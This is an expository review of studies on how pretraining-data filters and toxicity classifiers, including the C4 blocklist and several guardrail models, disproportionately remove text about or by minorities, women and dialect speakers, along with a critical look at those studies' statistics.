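The most direct way to find out what a filter deletes is to compare a corpus before and after filtering. C4 is one of the few corpora for which outsiders can do this, because Google published the scripts that produce it. Running them costs thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues, mostly from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, ran them and released three versions of the corpus in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021).

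| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| After every rule except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Finished corpus | 365 million | 156 billion |

The last two versions differ only in the blocklist, so comparing them isolates its effect. The blocklist removed 30 million documents, which made up 7.6% of the total but held 42 billion tokens, or 21% of the text. Removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained.

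Longer documents are more likely to be removed because a single listed word is enough to remove a document. If one word in every 10,000 were on the list, and such words fell at random, a document of n words would pass with probability (1 − 0.0001)^n. The list would then remove 4% of 400-word pages and 33% of 4,000-word pages. In practice, listed words cluster on certain pages, so length predicts removal less closely, but a long memoir or health guide is still more likely to be removed than a short product page. Page length may therefore explain some of the difference between groups, and Dodge and colleagues did not adjust for it.

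### What the C4 blocklist caught

Shutterstock says it chose the words for its search-suggestion list, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It calls the answer subjective and says it varies between cultures. Google's engineers later built the vocabulary of their T5 model from text filtered with this list. As a result, T5 had no token for "sex" and processed the word as "s" followed by "ex".

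Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 documents that the list had removed and used a standard algorithm to sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science and medicine, law and politics, religion, gaming, or infant care.

Some of the clusters in the other 69% were hate speech, and a cluster about gaming can include abusive posts. Sorting documents by vocabulary shows their topic but not whether they are abusive, which is what a developer wants to know. The result does show that a list made up largely of sexual words removed a great deal of text on other subjects.

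### Words for identities

Dodge and colleagues then asked which identity words were most common among the removed documents. They searched for 22 sets of terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and scored each with a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [ P(term and removed) / (P(term) × P(removed)) ] = log [ P(removed | term) / P(removed) ]

The right-hand side is the logarithm of the ratio of the removal rate for documents with the term to the removal rate for all documents. A score of zero means the blocklist removed documents with the term at the same rate as documents overall, and a positive score means it removed them more often.

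"Lesbian" scored highest, followed by "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual". "Latina" and "Latino", which the search counted together, came next. Words for transgender people ranked in the middle. "Muslim", "Jewish" and "African American" were lower, and "white" and "European" were at the bottom. No term seems to have scored below zero, probably because long documents are more likely to contain both an identity word and a listed word.

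The list removed pages that name a sexual orientation, not just pages about minorities, since "heterosexual" ranks third. But pages about straight people seldom name their orientation. The word "straight" ranks near the bottom, but its score means little because the word has so many other uses. The same is true of "black" and "white".

Readers can use the scores to rank the terms but not to estimate what share of documents the list removed, because Dodge and colleagues published the scores as a chart without the removal rates or the base of the logarithm. If they used natural logarithms, a score of 2 would mean that the list removed 56% of the documents with a term, compared with 30% if they used base 2.

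Dodge and colleagues also read a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were "non-offensive or non-sexual". Some of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. The round percentages suggest that they read 50 documents for each word, in which case the true figures could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay". Most of the removed documents that mentioned these words were still the kind of material the blocklist was meant to remove.

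That is a point in the list's favour, but a filter can still delete a lot of harmless text about a group when most of its removals are justified. Suppose that 1,000 documents mention lesbians and the list removes 500 of them. If 22% of the removed documents and all of the survivors are harmless, the list has deleted 110 of 610 harmless documents. That is 18%, more than twice the list's overall removal rate. The figure of 500 is invented, and calculating the real loss would require the removal rate for each term and a reading of the documents that survived. The audit reports neither.

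### Dialects

The counts of identity words only cover text about a group, so to study text by a group, Dodge and colleagues looked at dialect. They thought it both infeasible and ethically questionable to work out who had written each page. They used a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets with locations, which combines the tweets' words with census data on race and ethnicity to learn which words are typical of which population. For each document, the model gives a probability for each of four varieties: African American Language (AAL), Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English, and other. The team labelled each document with the most probable variety.

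The blocklist removed 42% of the documents labelled AAL and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, compared with 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned and 7.2% of the rest. Because the overall removal rate was 7.6%, the blocklist cut AAL's share of the corpus by about 37%. AAL was already extremely scarce, so the filtering amplified its exclusion. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of documents were labelled White-aligned, 0.09% Hispanic-aligned and 0.07% AAL.

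Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, repeated the count for AAL with the same detector. They found 447,032 documents before the blocklist and 280,604 after it, a removal rate of 37%. The list also changed which features of the dialect remained. The dropped "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the feature they detected most often before filtering, but it was much rarer afterwards. Deas and colleagues think the loss may therefore fall unevenly on speakers from different regions and classes.

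One reason for the high removal rate is that the list includes a form of the N-word that many Black speakers use among themselves without hostility. The detector may also inflate the figure. It was trained on tweets, so it probably associates casual and profane words with AAL. If so, it will label some unrelated profane pages as AAL, and the list will remove them for their profanity. Speakers of AAL who checked a sample of the labelled documents found features of the dialect in fewer than half of them. The 42% is therefore a removal rate for documents whose vocabulary resembles tweets from Black neighbourhoods. The rate for text actually written in AAL could be higher or lower, though a gap of 42% to 6% would be hard to explain by labelling errors alone.

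### Countries and sentiment in the finished corpus

In the audit, Dodge and colleagues also examined the finished corpus without comparing it to an earlier version. They looked up the server's country for 175,000 randomly chosen pages and found that 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03% (about 27 pages), although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers.

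A server's location is a poor guide to where a writer lives, because a business in Lagos may well rent space in an American data centre. The true shares are probably less extreme. The crawler's bias towards well-linked sites, the language classifier's 99% certainty threshold, the cleaning rules and the blocklist could each have contributed to the figures. The audit did not measure the country shares at each step, so the figures cannot be attributed to filtering.

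The other result concerns sentiment towards ethnic groups. Dodge and colleagues first tested UnifiedQA, a version of T5 further trained to answer questions. They asked it 294,000 questions, each about two people of different ethnicities, such as an Arab woman and a Jewish woman who take a class together. The model had to say which of them was, for example, a bad driver, although nothing in the question indicated the answer. Its choices were favourable to the person described as Jewish 67.1% of the time, the highest rate among the 15 ethnicities. The rate was 39.3% for "Black", 37.0% for "Arab" and 36.6% for "African", the lowest.

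They then looked for a matching pattern in C4 by counting the positive and negative words in every paragraph containing "Jewish" or "Arab". Of 3.4 million such words in paragraphs containing "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% of 1.2 million for "Arab". Most counts of harmful text don't include this kind of comparison between groups.

The evidence that C4 caused the model's bias is weak, as Dodge and colleagues acknowledge. The size of the gap depends on the word list. Two other lists gave gaps of 2.0 and 1.4 points in the same direction. The team had also chosen these two groups because the model treated them so differently. With only two groups, there was an even chance that sentiment in C4 would match the direction of the model's bias by coincidence. A proper test would check whether sentiment in C4 predicts the model's answers for all 15 ethnicities.

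The gap also varied by source. It was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles. Al Jazeera articles showed no gap, and only about 43% of the sentiment words were positive for either group, though these figures are each based on a few thousand words. A developer could in principle change the balance by choosing different sources, but Dodge and colleagues doubt that this would work for many kinds of bias at once. They measured sentiment only in the finished corpus, so it is unclear whether the blocklist widened or narrowed the gap.

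### The steps before the blocklist

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists, and most newer corpora don't use C4's. The audit still matters for newer models because C4 stayed in use. In 2024 Penedo and colleagues described it as still common in training mixtures. More importantly, the blocklist was a small part of C4's filtering. Earlier rules, such as those on punctuation and length, cut 1.1 billion documents to 395 million, a loss of 64%, and the audit gives no removal rates by dialect or identity for those rules.

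The proportions are similar in recent pipelines. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report that blocking web addresses removed 2.3 billion documents, or 0.9% of the pool. Rules on document length removed 103 billion, about 40%, and rules on symbols another 57 billion. Rules this strict could remove more of a community's text than any filter for offensive content. Testing this requires running several kinds of filter on the same text and comparing what each one removes.

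### Seven filters on the same web pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, first surveyed how developers say they handle harmful content, then compared web text before and after filtering. They collected 55 technical reports by taking models from six public leaderboards and adding papers that the models' reports referred to. The reports described eight approaches, including training only on trusted sources such as Wikipedia, using blocklists or classifiers, and applying the developer's own safety policy, with no further detail.

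The reports on ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral, mentioned no filtering of pretraining data for harm. The report on Google's Gemma covered it in a couple of general sentences. Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey shows that disclosure declined, at least up to 2024, when the newest models in the survey came out. They conclude that developers have lost interest in filtering pretraining data and now rely on corrections after pretraining, but the survey can't establish this, because a company may filter carefully without reporting it. They single out Dolma's developers for having checked how their toxicity classifier treated different dialects.

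The experiment used five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. Software found people's names in the text and matched them to Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, which records gender, place of birth and occupation. These details were used to sort each mention into one of four groups: Western men, Western women, post-colonial men and post-colonial women. "Post-colonial" here includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

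Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on samples of web text and counted how many mentions of people each filter removed. Before filtering, an average sample had about 128,000 mentions. Two thirds were of Western men, 17% of Western women, 12% of post-colonial men and 4% of post-colonial women.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
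| Shutterstock blocklist, used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of hateful terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter with Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
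| Quality filter with Reddit-linked pages as reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The Shutterstock list and two of the classifiers clearly removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier's main conclusion is that blocklists and toxicity classifiers always do this, which is not quite true of Hatebase, since it removed mentions of post-colonial men slightly more often than mentions of Western women. The differences for Perspective are too small to mean anything, as 0.11% of the mentions of post-colonial women in a sample is about six mentions.

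The two quality filters removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women, and they changed the overall mix more than the Shutterstock blocklist did. Based on the removal rates in the table, women's share of mentions falls slightly, from 21.5% to 21.2%, after the blocklist, but rises to 22.1% after the Wikipedia-based filter and 24.7% after the Reddit-based one. Stranisci and Hardmeier do not explain why the quality filters favour pages that mention women.

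These calculations understate how much the blocklist removed from C4. Google's engineers deleted every page that contained a listed word, whereas Stranisci and Hardmeier removed only the sentence with the word. They ran the quality filters on whole documents, so the rows of the table are not fully comparable. Deleting whole pages with the blocklist would have removed more mentions of every group, and possibly a different mix.

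The sentences that the toxicity filters removed help to explain the gap between women and men. Among Western women in these sentences, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which is not in the top five for Western women in the full sample. "Model" was in the top five for post-colonial women in the removed sentences but not in the full sample. Men's occupations were much the same in both. Pornography therefore accounts for a good part of women's extra loss, as it does for most of the removed C4 pages that mentioned lesbians. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing this material is not necessarily bad.

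Other removals look like mistakes. The Shutterstock words that matched most often were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". The sentences were chosen because they name a person, so many of the matches for "dick" are probably men called Dick. The top five matches for Hatebase included the phrases "of white" and "married to", and a filter that treats "married to" as a sign of hate will remove ordinary biography.

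The filters also flagged different sentences as harmful. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Dolma's classifier 2,649. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, but only 36% of those that Dolma's classifier flagged. Much of the difference in the totals comes from thresholds, since Stranisci and Hardmeier required a probability of at least 0.8 from Perspective and profanity-check. Even so, which text counts as toxic in these studies, and which people the filters remove, depends on the filter used.

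Quality filtering did little to remove toxic text. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those that at least one blocklist or toxicity classifier had flagged (93.5% in the paper's text). The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Both filters therefore kept flagged sentences at a higher rate than sentences overall, and the stricter Reddit-based filter increased their share of the text by about a quarter. Some of the flagged sentences were false alarms of the "married to" kind, but the result agrees with Luccioni and Viviano's finding that hate speech is about as common on pages with good perplexity scores as on pages with bad ones. A developer who relies on a quality filter instead of a toxicity filter can expect most of the abuse to remain.

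All of these figures concern people notable enough to have a Wikidata entry, and Wikidata contains more men than women and more Westerners than non-Westerners. The study doesn't measure how filtering affects posts about "my wife" or "the Somali families on our street". It also doesn't measure the effect on text written by women, because a page that names a woman may have been written by anyone.

### Flag rates for transgender people, women and regions

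A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), searched about 103,000 Common Crawl pages for named people and added terms for gender identities and nationalities. It tested four filters: the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, Dolma's classifier, and HateBERT, a language model retrained on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. It also tested three guardrails, which are models that check what users write to a chatbot and what it writes back: Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic model MD-Judge.

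The table gives the share of each group's sentences that each system flagged, for five of the seven systems. Of the remaining two, HateBERT flagged almost nothing in any group, and MD-Judge followed much the same pattern as the other guardrails.

| Sentences mentioning | Shutterstock | Hatebase | Dolma's classifier | Llama Guard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 43.6% |
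| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 56.5% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 98.7% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 37.9% |

Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages on 72,659 sentences that, by their description, at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the percentages are much higher than they would be for web text as a whole. In this set, the Shutterstock list removed three quarters of the sentences that mention transgender people and nearly half of those that mention men, whereas in the earlier experiment it removed about 2% of sentences naming men.

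This changes what a high rate means. If F stands for "flagged by at least one filter", S for "flagged by the Shutterstock list" and g for "mentions the group", the table reports

P(S | g, F) = P(S | g) / P(F | g)

Suppose the Shutterstock list flags 1% of all sentences about one group, and the other filters flag a further 0.3%. The group's rate in the study would be 1/1.3, or 77%. If the list flags 5% of sentences about a second group and the other filters flag a further 5.3%, that group's rate would be 5/10.3, or 49%, even though the list removes sentences about the second group five times as often. The published gap between transgender and cisgender people therefore doesn't show which group's sentences the list removes more often.

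The set also does not exactly match the paper's description, although it clearly contains many flagged sentences. If at least one of the four filters had flagged every sentence, the four rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender people they add up to 77%, so at least 23% of those sentences passed all four filters as the tables count them. The paper does not explain this discrepancy.

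The rates do show why a group's sentences get flagged. Flagged sentences about transgender people and women are more often flagged for a word on the mainly sexual Shutterstock list than those about cisgender people and men. This fits the results of the C4 audit and the occupation results in the earlier experiment. Sentences about Western Europe match the list of hateful terms more often. The guardrails' higher rates for women and transgender people may have the same cause, because the flags from two of the three guardrails matched those from the Shutterstock list fairly well, and those from the other filters much less.

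The paper concludes that "all filters and guardrails" flag marginalised groups too often, but its tables contradict this. Hatebase and the Dolma classifier flagged a smaller share of sentences about transgender people than about cisgender people. Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged sentences about non-binary people less often than sentences about men.

The figures for Central America look like an accident of the sample. A blocklist flagged 99.3% of the region's sentences and a list of hateful terms flagged 0.2%, as one would expect from many near-copies of a few sexual advertisements rather than varied writing about Guatemala or Costa Rica. The study found 9,975 sentences across all 17 world regions and included any region with at least 50. It does not report how many sentences each region had or how many websites they came from. Its significance tests treat each sentence as separate evidence,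 which makes a result from a few repetitive pages look much more certain than it is.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students, a man and a woman, to read 500 of the sentences, decide whether they would remove each one, and describe what harm might follow from keeping it and from removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by a filter and 91.3% of those flagged by a guardrail. Their most frequent reasons for keeping a sentence were that it held practical information (76 sentences), expressed a political view (54) or represented a group (37). One sentence described how doctors examine warts, and Dolma's classifier was the only filter to flag it.

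The 88.5% is not the filters' error rate, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed. These tend to be borderline cases, so the students probably saw too few of the sentences that every system would reject. The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but two people who both usually answer "keep" will often agree by chance. Their agreement corrected for chance was 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

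Some of their reasons for keeping text are also open to dispute. They recommended keeping an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad", which all three guardrails had flagged, because removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented, but they would have removed similar advertisements because those treated women as merchandise. An agency's sales copy is about sex workers but unlikely to be written by them, so they probably don't lose much when a filter deletes it.

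The students' verdict seems to conflict with the C4 audit, in which only 22% of the removed documents about lesbians and 36% of those about gay people were harmless, because the two studies asked different questions. Dodge and colleagues asked whether a whole document was sexual or offensive, using a random sample of removed documents on two subjects where pornography is common. Stranisci and colleagues asked whether a single sentence was bad enough to delete, after inviting the reader to consider what would be lost by deleting it. A reader can find a sentence crude and still keep it. The share of removals that count as mistakes depends heavily on the question asked, and neither study's figure applies to filters in general.

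### From removed documents to trained models

The C4 comparison is the most reliable of the three studies for choosing a filter because it used the real corpus and the filter its developers ran. But before-and-after comparisons cannot show whether removing text makes a model worse. Dodge and colleagues describe poor performance on text from and about minorities as "a direct consequence" of removing such text, although they trained no models to test this. Stranisci and Hardmeier leave the link to models' behaviour for future work.

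The link between what a filter removes and how a model behaves may not be simple. By Deas and colleagues' count, the blocklist removed about 166,000 documents labelled AAL from C4 and left 281,000. The remaining documents may be enough for a model to learn most of AAL, or the loss may do serious harm because the missing documents contain the conversational forms that the list removed most. Deleting pornography tagged "lesbian" may improve how a model writes about lesbians, while deleting pages on same-sex marriage may make it worse. Separating these effects requires training models that differ only in whether the filter ran.

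## Toxicity classifiers tested on identity words, dialect and reclaimed slurs

Comparing a corpus before and after filtering shows which pages the filter removed, but seldom why it removed a harmless one. To find out why, researchers run toxicity classifiers on short texts that people have already judged and examine the errors. Much of this work comes from comment moderation and began before developers used such classifiers to clean pretraining corpora. Four causes account for most of the errors researchers have found.

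### Identity words that occur mostly in abuse

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled, and words that are more common in the toxic comments raise the scores it gives. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced this effect in a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit that makes Perspective, and had noticed that harmless statements such as "I am a gay man" received high toxicity scores.

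"Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so a comment with the word was six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. The ratio was five for "queer", four for "homosexual" and 1.3 for "white". About 9.6% of the comments in the test sample were toxic, which implies that more than half of those with "gay" were. A classifier that labels every comment containing "gay" as toxic will therefore be right about most of them on this data.

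Dixon and colleagues measured the error by putting about 50 identity words into sentence templates, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___". This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Sentences from the same template differ only in the identity word, so any difference in their scores must come from that word.

They then tried to correct this by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the worst-affected words, matching them by length because toxic comments tend to be short. For comparison, they trained another classifier with 4,620 random passages. They trained each version ten times and added up how far each word's false-positive rate (the share of harmless sentences flagged) was from the overall rate. The total fell 29%, from 74.1 to 52.9, with the chosen passages and rose slightly with the random ones. Accuracy on ordinary comments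 hardly changed.

These totals probably cover all ten training runs, because a single classifier tested on 50 words could not produce a total above 50. If so, the average word's false-positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the remedy and 11 points afterwards. The remedy took little work but left most of the problem in place, and it helps only with words that the developer thinks to include.

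Template sentences are also simpler than real comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) later released a large test set of real comments labelled for the identities they mention. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, with more than five million queries during 2024. The study made small changes to the texts and estimated how much each word contributed to the score. It found that the services still relied on identity words such as "black" to detect hate speech.

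### Annotators who misread a dialect

A classifier can also learn the mistakes of the people who labelled its training data. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets labelled by online workers. They used the dialect detector that Dodge and colleagues later used on C4, and found that the more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American Language (AAL), the more likely workers were to have labelled it offensive or abusive.

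Classifiers trained on these labels repeated the pattern. The one trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive AAL tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive White-aligned tweets. It also passed 7.9% of the offensive or hateful White-aligned tweets as harmless, compared with 1.1% of the AAL ones. The other classifier wrongly labelled 26.0% of AAL tweets abusive, compared with 4.5% of White-aligned tweets.

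The smaller collection was built from about 1,000 terms on the Hatebase list, and workers labelled only a sixth of its tweets harmless, so the 46.3% is not the error rate for everyday AAL. Sap and colleagues therefore ran the same classifier on 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey. On average, it gave tweets by African American writers a 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by White writers. This test compares writers by stated race, so it doesn't depend on a dialect detector. It does assume that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge.

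In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a classifier on each of five datasets of labelled tweets. All five classifiers predicted abuse more often in African American Language (AAL), so the problem is not confined to one badly made dataset.

Sap and colleagues also tested whether knowing a tweet's dialect would change how annotators rated it. They gave 1,351 tweets to three separate sets of workers. One set saw only the tweets, another also saw each tweet's likely dialect, and the third was asked to consider the writer's likely race. The table shows how workers answered when asked whether the AAL tweets could offend anyone.

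| What workers were told | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| Likely race of the writer | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% |

The tweets were the same, so the instructions must have caused the change. Some workers may have understood the tweets better, and others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three quarters of the workers described themselves as White.

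*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAL as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black text as toxic. Perspective's scores for anti-Black text matched these annotators' ratings more closely than other annotators' ratings.

Newer tests find the same bias against AAL. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, gave AAL text average toxicity scores 1.8 times as high as standard English text, and average "identity hate" scores 8.8 times as high. Ratios of averages can mislead, because a score that rises from 0.001 to 0.009 is still too low for removal at any usual threshold. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during later training, on paired texts in AAL and mainstream English. The models'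 choices matched human preferences about 4% less often for AAL, and they often scored the AAL version lower. Reward models do a different job from the 2019 tweet classifiers, so their much smaller gap doesn't show that the bias has shrunk.

### Reclaimed slurs and in-group humour

Some harmless posts contain the same words that abusers use. Members of a group may use a slur among themselves with pride or affection, and a short post often doesn't reveal who wrote it. Drag queens also commonly use mock rudeness to build solidarity. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists, who can write politely.

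HateCheck, a public set of test sentences from 2021, includes pairs that use the same slur, once as an attack and once in solidarity. According to Sabadin and colleagues, the four systems first tested on it correctly classified only 18% to 40% of the reclaimed slurs as harmless, although they classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. A likely reason is that friendly uses of slurs are rarer in training data than friendly swearing.

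In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) built a larger test from real posts. They started with tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, chose those that used a slur in a seemingly harmless way, and replaced the slur with a blank. They then filled the resulting 109 templates with eight different slurs for LGBTQ+ people. Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged whether each post would be harmful if a member of the targeted group had written it, and whether it would be if an outsider had. They judged 15.5% of posts harmful from a group member and 82.4% harmful from an outsider.

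GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, found 97% of the posts that annotators considered harmful if written by a group member, but only 18% of the posts it flagged were harmful by that standard. Since 15.5% of all the posts were harmful, these figures imply that it flagged roughly 80% of the harmless ones. The same calculation gives about 70% for Meta's LLaMA 2 and just under 40% for Mistral. The choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in these models' scores but at most 5% of the variation in the annotators', so the models reacted to particular words much more than people did.

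Dorn and colleagues selected posts that Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, had already scored as highly toxic, so these error rates are for hard cases and not for posts by gender-queer people in general.

Dorn and colleagues also looked at 464 posts whose wording shows that the writer belongs to the group, such as "some of us". On these, no model scored above 0.24 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful posts found. They conclude that the models do worst where the writer's identity is clearest. But F1 also falls when harmful posts are rare, and the published figures suggest that only about 15 of the 464 were harmful. If that is right, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless posts among them, a smaller share than in the full set. The models may therefore have made a little use of the clues to the writer's identity, though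 they still made many errors.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested newer systems on 300 posts containing the N-word, an anti-gay slur or a misogynist slur. They tested four general language models, including GPT-4o, and four systems built for moderation, with Perspective for comparison. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post, and in 59% of posts a majority considered the slur reclaimed. The systems' agreement with the majority, corrected for chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the N-word, it was negative for nearly every system.

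WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute, flagged every reclaimed use of a slur and almost every derogatory use. It was built to judge requests to chatbots, so it may treat any slur as a sign of a harmful request. As a group, the general models did no better or worse than the specialised ones.

### Sexual health and sexual content

Health advice, sex education and pornography name the same body parts and acts. Dolma's classifier, which flagged the sentence about examining warts, was trained on online comments collected by Jigsaw, and in such comments words for body parts are often used as insults. A classifier trained on few medical examples is likely to flag these words on a clinic's page too. Such errors particularly affect groups whose health information is often about sex, such as gay men reading about HIV prevention.

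There is less evidence for this cause than for the others. Stranisci and colleagues found an overlap between two guardrails and the mainly sexual Shutterstock list. This could be because the guardrails react to sexual vocabulary, or because the list catches a lot of real pornography. A test like Dixon's would show which explanation is right by putting the same anatomical words into medical, educational and pornographic sentences.

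### How rare abuse turns small error rates into large losses

How these errors affect a corpus depends on how common toxic text is. Suppose, with invented figures, that two groups have 10,000 texts each and that 2% of each group's texts are toxic. A classifier catches 80% of the toxic texts in both groups, but wrongly flags 10% of the first group's harmless texts and 3% of the second's.

Each group has 200 toxic texts, of which the classifier catches 160. It also flags 980 of the first group's 9,800 harmless texts, so 980 of its 1,140 flags, or 86%, are wrong. For the second group it flags 294 harmless texts, and 65% of its 454 flags are wrong. In general, if π is the toxic share, r the share of toxic texts caught and f the false-positive rate, then

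share of flagged texts that are harmless = f(1 − π) / [f(1 − π) + rπ]

The filter removes 11.4% of the first group's texts and 4.5% of the second's, although toxic texts are equally common in both. If half the texts were toxic, as in Dixon's templates, only 11% of the flagged texts in the first group and 4% in the second would be harmless. A classifier can therefore look accurate on a balanced test even when most of the text it deletes from a corpus is harmless.

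False-positive rates measured on hard test sets overstate the rates on ordinary web pages. Perspective, for example, removed only about 0.1% of mentions of named people in Stranisci and Hardmeier's web samples. But people can't individually review millions of flagged pages from a web crawl, whereas a comment platform can send doubtful cases to a moderator. *Lost in Moderation* notes that Jigsaw advises against full automation.

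### How far better labels, thresholds and context help

The usual reply is that these are faults of particular classifiers and that developers can correct them. The most direct correction is better labels. When Sap and colleagues told annotators the dialect, the share of "yes" answers for AAL tweets fell by about a fifth. They did not retrain a classifier on the new labels, so their experiment doesn't show how much better labels would reduce the 46% error rate.

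*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) argues that even with perfect labels, a classifier can learn to associate African American Language (AAL) with abuse if the two often occur together in the data. The paper's remedy is adversarial training, which penalises the classifier when its internal representation of a text reveals the dialect. This requires a dialect detector, and *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of such remedies, warns that detecting dialect from writing is contested and can amount to guessing a writer's race. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) reports difficulties in automatically correcting bias related to slurs, identity words and AAL.

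A developer can also raise the threshold. Suppose that in the invented example this halves both false-positive rates, to 5% and 1.5%, and lowers the share of toxic texts caught to 60%. The gap between the two rates shrinks from 7 points to 3.5, but the first group's harmless texts are still more than three times as likely to be removed. The filter also misses more abuse, including abuse aimed at that group.

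Whether a better threshold exists depends on how well the classifier ranks hateful texts above harmless ones. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems on English sentences from HateCheck. They used 973 harmless sentences that resemble hate, including reclaimed slurs and replies that quote abuse, and about 140 hateful sentences without slurs or swearing. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen hateful sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.

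| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% | 61% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, small version | 41% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, large version | 26% | 9% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 61% | 1% | 0.87 |

Individual human annotators reached 0.99 on a comparable measure. The toxicity classifier ranks these sentences little better than chance, so no threshold can make it accurate. PolyGuard ranks them best but flags more harmless sentences than the other models do, so a higher threshold for flagging would probably help. Qwen3Guard's results depend heavily on how its middle category, "controversial", is counted. When Sabadin and colleagues counted it as a flag, the small version flagged at least 78% of the harmless English sentences instead of 41%.

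The larger Qwen3Guard made fewer errors of both kinds, which is good evidence that more capable models reduce the problem in English. Other languages did not all improve as much. In nine of the eleven languages tested, the average ranking score rose from 0.65 to 0.81 between the small and large versions, but in Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it stayed at 0.54. PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic sentences, its highest rate in any language, and still missed 16% of the hateful ones. Sabadin and colleagues run or advise a company that develops moderation systems, but they tested only public models on public sentences. The three guard models were built to check chatbot conversations, so this test was outside their intended use.

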